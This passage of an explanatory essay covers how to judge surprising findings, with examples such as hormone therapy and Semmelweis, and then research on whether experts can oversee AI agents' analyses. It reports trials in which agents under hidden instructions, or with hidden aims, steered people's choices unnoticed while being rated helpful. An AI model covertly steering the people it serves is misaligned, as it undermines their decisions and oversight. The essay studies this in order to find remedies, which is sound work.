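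Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 similar women don't. In each of the first two years, 30 users and 20 non-users have a heart attack, and in each of the next three years, 18 users and 20 non-users do. A trial that follows everyone for all five years counts 114 heart attacks among users and 100 among non-users. A study that begins in the third year counts 54 among users and 60 among non-users, so the hormones look protective.

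When researchers divided the women in the Women's Health Initiative's observational study by how long they had been taking hormones, the results for heart disease were consistent with the Initiative's trial. The records had contained much of the answer, but the original studies had started follow-up at the wrong time. Many researchers now follow patients from their first dose, which *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* calls a new-user design.

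The trial did not settle everything either, because most of the women in it had started hormones long after the menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports relative risks from the trial of 0.89 for women less than ten years past the menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.71 for those twenty or more years past it. Researchers divided the women this way afterwards, so the differences could partly reflect a search for patterns. But timing may explain some of the disagreement with the observational studies, which included younger women.

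Few people had reason to look for the error while the result was plausible. With a prior of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%, a statistically significant finding still has a 27% chance of being false.

### Handwashing in Vienna

Doctors made the opposite error with Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor at Vienna's general hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives worked in the second. Which clinic a woman entered depended mostly on the day she arrived. From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of the women in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 3.9% in the second.

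Semmelweis ruled out explanations that applied equally to both clinics, such as bad air over the city. He also ruled out overcrowding, because it was worse in the second clinic. The decisive clue came in 1847, when a colleague cut a finger during an autopsy and died of an illness that looked like childbed fever. Doctors and students often came to the maternity ward straight from autopsies, but midwives did not. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students carried something from the corpses on their hands, and that May he had them wash in a chlorine solution. Deaths in the first clinic fell from 57 of 312 women in April to 6 of 268 in June.

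A single drop like this could be due to chance or the season, but the two clinics allow a difference-in-differences comparison. In 1848 the death rate was about 1.3% in both. Since 1841–46 it had fallen by 8.7 percentage points in the first clinic and 2.5 points in the second, so the estimated effect is about six deaths avoided per hundred women.

Many leading doctors still rejected the theory. It contradicted the common view that the disease had many causes, including bad air, and Semmelweis could not identify what doctors' hands were carrying, because germ theory came later. He also didn't publish a full account until 1861, so some critics knew more about his theory than his data. A low prior was understandable, but handwashing takes little effort and childbed fever killed thousands of women, so doctors should have needed very little confidence in the theory to act on it. Even a doctor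 who gave it a 10% chance of being true had good reason to wash.

People with unpopular theories often cite Semmelweis, but his case is little evidence of how often such theories are right, because people remember the rejected claims that turned out to be true and forget most of the others.

### Tests that do not depend on plausibility

Intuition was right about asthma and wrong about hormones and handwashing. In each case, evidence that could distinguish a true finding from one produced by bias would have been a better guide.

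One way to test a counterintuitive finding is to make a new prediction before anyone looks at the relevant data. The prediction is useful only if the competing explanations imply different results. For example, if asthma itself protected patients, asthmatics treated at home should also have survived more often than other patients treated at home, but they should have died more often if intensive care explained the asthmatics' higher survival. Running the same analysis on another hospital's records may only reproduce the same confounding.

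Suppose a prediction comes true 80% of the time if a claim is true and 20% if the claim is false. A success then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. The claim at 12% in the table rises to 36% after one success and to 69% after a second, independent success.

Negative controls also measure the false-positive rate used in the formula. If a method finds significant effects for 15 of 50 treatments known to do nothing, its real false-positive rate is probably nearer 30% than 5%, provided those treatments are subject to similar biases as the one being studied. An analyst can then use the right-hand column of the table instead of arguing about how odd the finding looks.

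A randomised trial removes the confounding and brings the false-positive rate back to 5%. With 80% power, a significant result would raise the claim's probability of being true from 12% to 69%, and a null result would lower it to 3%. A surprising finding is therefore worth a trial even when it is probably false, if the benefit would be large. But nobody could ethically send asthmatics with pneumonia home at random, and even a large trial, like the hormone trial, may mostly enrol people who differ from those who would use the treatment.

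The remaining test is the method's past accuracy. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of deciding how far to trust a source. People can compare its past claims with what turned out to be true, or they can trust it more when it agrees with their own beliefs, which is often all they can do. In the paper's simulations, 50 simulated people received reports that were right 66% of the time and shared their conclusions. Those who adjusted their trust according to their beliefs learned faster at first, but those who kept their trust fixed later overtook them. In some runs, the first group split into camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite of what they claimed.

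Checking a method's past claims against outcomes avoids this trap. If researchers have tested 20 of a method's earlier surprising findings and 12 held up, a new one starts with about a 60% probability of being true, however plausible or implausible it seems. The record has to cover similar problems, because an AI agent's skill at writing code or proving theorems doesn't show how often its causal findings from confounded records are true, though experts may defer to the agent because of that skill. The record also has to cover surprising findings, since a method could be right about everything doctors already expected and wrong about everything else.

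Such a record is hard to build because people usually follow up only the findings they believe. If a hospital drops every result its doctors find implausible, it never learns how many of those results were true. It could estimate this by also testing a random sample of the rejected findings.

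## Whether human experts can check an AI agent's analysis

Organisations that use AI agents to analyse data will usually want an expert to check the work before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind this arrangement, which is that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The check adds little if the expert approves whatever the agent suggests, and it does harm if the expert rejects sound results.

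### A trial with coin-flip opinions

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of who makes the decisions when people who practise causal inference work with an AI agent. The 50 participants worked for about an hour with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They analysed synthetic observational data from an invented farming cooperative, where some members had signed up for an advice service. The board had to decide whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. It wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

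The analysts had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions and their options.

| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjustment for recorded differences between farms |
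| Farms covered | Farms that enrolled | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Offer it to everyone | End it |

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. An analyst who ignored the agent would have matched its preference half the time.

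The analysts matched the agent on 86% of the first four decisions. The agent's support for an option made them 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. Even when the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time. 杨 reports in an article for the Chinese technology site IT之家 that research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

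The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Analysts also seemed more willing to recommend something their own estimate did not support if the agent favoured it, but that 23-point difference was not significant either (p = 0.110).

The indirect effect may have been much larger. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service from the coin flips for the first four decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because an analyst who has chosen a measure and a method that give an estimate well above 4% has little left to decide.

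Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its opinions.

People who left out the agent may not have been deceiving themselves, because someone who is asked why they chose a method will naturally give reasons for the method. But a manager reading their explanations could not have told how much the agent had influenced them. People also fail to report influences when no AI is involved. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, manipulated listing prices swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

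### When both options are defensible

Studies of over-reliance normally count how often people accept wrong advice. That method doesn't work here because neither option was wrong. Some choices, such as which farms to count, changed which question the analysis answered. An analyst with no strong view on which question the board wanted answered lost no accuracy by accepting a reasonable argument, and probably saved time.

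Many of the analysts may have had no view. On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, where the first number or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later judgements towards it.

Most of the analysts would have accepted the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way, so the board can learn very little from their approval about which option suits it. The board might not even learn that there was a choice, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree, and on 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

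Deference also matters more when many analysts use the same model. In the trial, the coin flips spread the agents' preferences evenly. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose that two analysts work separately with such an agent, and that each follows it on each of the four analytical decisions with a probability of 86%. The chance that they make the same choice on one decision is

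0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

and the chance that they make all four choices alike is 0.76⁴, or about 33%. If they had flipped coins, it would have been 6%. A board that received two matching reports from different consultants would probably treat the second as confirmation of the first, although much of the agreement came from the model they shared.

KIberblick lists several limits that Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, there was only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had worked professionally in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist who knew what boards usually mean by productivity might have resisted more, and an agent without such instructions might have argued less. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 participants had started, which hardly matters for an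 effect of 72 points but would be a reason for caution if the effect were borderline.

People who defer to an AI adviser can find it helpful even when it makes their decisions worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold, and at least three quarters of the participants still called them helpful. The participants weren't experts analysing data, so the result doesn't show how often an analyst would accept a bad study design.

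### The analysts who worked without the agent

The trial also had a small comparison group, and the agent appears useful in press accounts of the comparison. 杨 reports serious errors of method or coding in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. The paper's abstract does not mention this comparison.

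According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the group was 11 people who chose to work without AI. If so, 55% means six analyses out of 11, and 6% means three out of 50. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. But with only 11 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 55% figure is about 28% to 79%.

The bigger problem is confounding. If the analysts chose whether to use the agent, those who avoided it may have been less skilled, less motivated or less used to the software, and any of these could also produce more errors. The comparison is some evidence that an agent prevents mistakes, but it would have been far stronger if the analysts had been assigned to groups at random.

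A smaller study suggests otherwise. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, even though this left them less time to finish. Here too, participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more.

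The two studies seem to disagree about whether expertise protects people because they measured different things. An expert can find an error in an invalid solution by examining it, but no amount of examination would reveal an error in a defensible choice in the cooperative's data.

### Looking for errors in published research

Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to test how well people find errors with and without AI. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had up to seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors, and propose two further checks of the conclusions. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and were told not to read the article, code or data themselves.

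| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the study's conclusions. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures in the table. ChatGPT may have drawn the researchers' attention to small problems and away from large ones, although the difference in minor errors could be due to chance.

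The human advantage was concentrated among human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata. These teams found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. But Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams in the share of known errors they missed, which averaged about 85% across all the teams. Even researchers working without AI are therefore a weak safeguard against errors in someone else's code, at least when they have only a day to find them.

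The AI results are also old. The manuscript dates from March 2026, but the teams did the work between February and November 2024, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers and found that both could reproduce a large share of the findings, so the 37% is out of date. The drop in major errors found by AI-assisted teams is harder to dismiss, because it may partly reflect how people behave when they have help. A better model could offset the drop by finding the errors itself, but it could also make people check even less.

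People also misjudged how ChatGPT had affected their speed. In focus groups the following year, researchers from the AI-assisted teams said it had sped up their work, but on average these teams had been no faster.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

The opposite mistake is "algorithm aversion", which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described in 2015 as a reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In most of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do and chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to human ones. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the model's.

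Later work showed that this aversion isn't universal. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and this made them less accurate.

Doctors also seem to discount AI advice in some settings. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis influenced them less than an equally informative rapid test. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study of radiologists given an AI tool that outperformed two thirds of them. Their average performance did not improve, because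 they did not know when to trust the tool over themselves and often overrode its confident predictions.

Telling people to be more sceptical is therefore a poor remedy for over-reliance. Suppose that an agent produces 1,000 analyses, of which 900 are sound. A reviewer rejects 90 of the sound ones and 60 of the 100 flawed ones, and replaces each with an analysis of their own, which is sound 70% of the time. The final number of sound analyses is

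810 + 0.7 × 150 = 915

so the review helps a little. If the reviewer catches only 30 of the flawed analyses, the total is 810 + 0.7 × 120 = 894, which is worse than no review at all. A replacement helps on average only if the reviewer's own analyses are sound more often than the rejected ones were. As agents improve, fewer flawed analyses remain to be caught, and a reviewer has to become more selective to do any good.

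### Remedies and the evidence for them

Of the proposed remedies, asking analysts for their own view before the agent gives one has the most direct evidence. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked them less, which may explain why few products work this way. In the farming cooperative experiment, analysts who already had a view still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which suggests that a prior view is only partial protection. If analysts wrote their view down first, their manager could at least see that they had switched and ask why.

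Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest having the agent give the strongest argument for each option. Their trial did not test this, because every agent argued for one side. The idea fits their finding that the agent influenced analysts by arguing for a single option, and it resembles the earlier remedy of imagining the opposite result. But an agent that prefers one option might argue for it more skilfully without anyone noticing. The obvious test would be to repeat the trial, giving half of the analysts one-sided agents and the rest two-sided agents. Turner suggests an informal version of the two-sided approach that anyone can use now, a file of standing instructions that tells the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

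Separate analyses by different models can reveal choices that a single agent would have made without reporting them, although agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks if they share leanings, as Claude Code and Codex did in the immigration task. When the choices are known, it is better to try every combination, but this covers only the choices someone has thought to list. The cooperative's four analytical decisions have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so an agent could run them all and show the board how many give a gain above 4%. If the answer depended mainly on the definition of productivity, the analyst could ask the board which definition it meant.

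Another remedy is for the analyst to write a plan before the agent starts work. InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (August 2026) described an agent for observational data that starts from an analysis plan supplied by the user. One part of the system carries out the analysis while another criticises it, and the agent writes a report and suggests next steps. A plan written in advance keeps the main design choices with the analyst and gives a reviewer something to compare the finished work with. It offers less protection if the analyst asks an agent to write the plan. So far the case for this approach rests on its design. Showing that it helps reviewers catch more errors would take an experiment like the ones above.

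How the assumptions are presented probably also matters. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they made its answer easier to check. A page that lists five choices and their effects on the estimate may therefore help experts more than a complete record of the agent's work.

Scientists tend to ask for a record of what the agent did. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, explains that someone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. This information helps a reviewer find errors, but it would have been little help to the cooperative's analysts, who knew which methods they had used and remembered them correctly.

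An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in some of the analyses they receive and counting how many they find. It can also include analyses known to be sound and count how many the reviewers reject. For choices with no right answer, it can flip a coin to decide which option the agent will favour. If reviewers approve whichever option the agent favours, the agent is making the decision.
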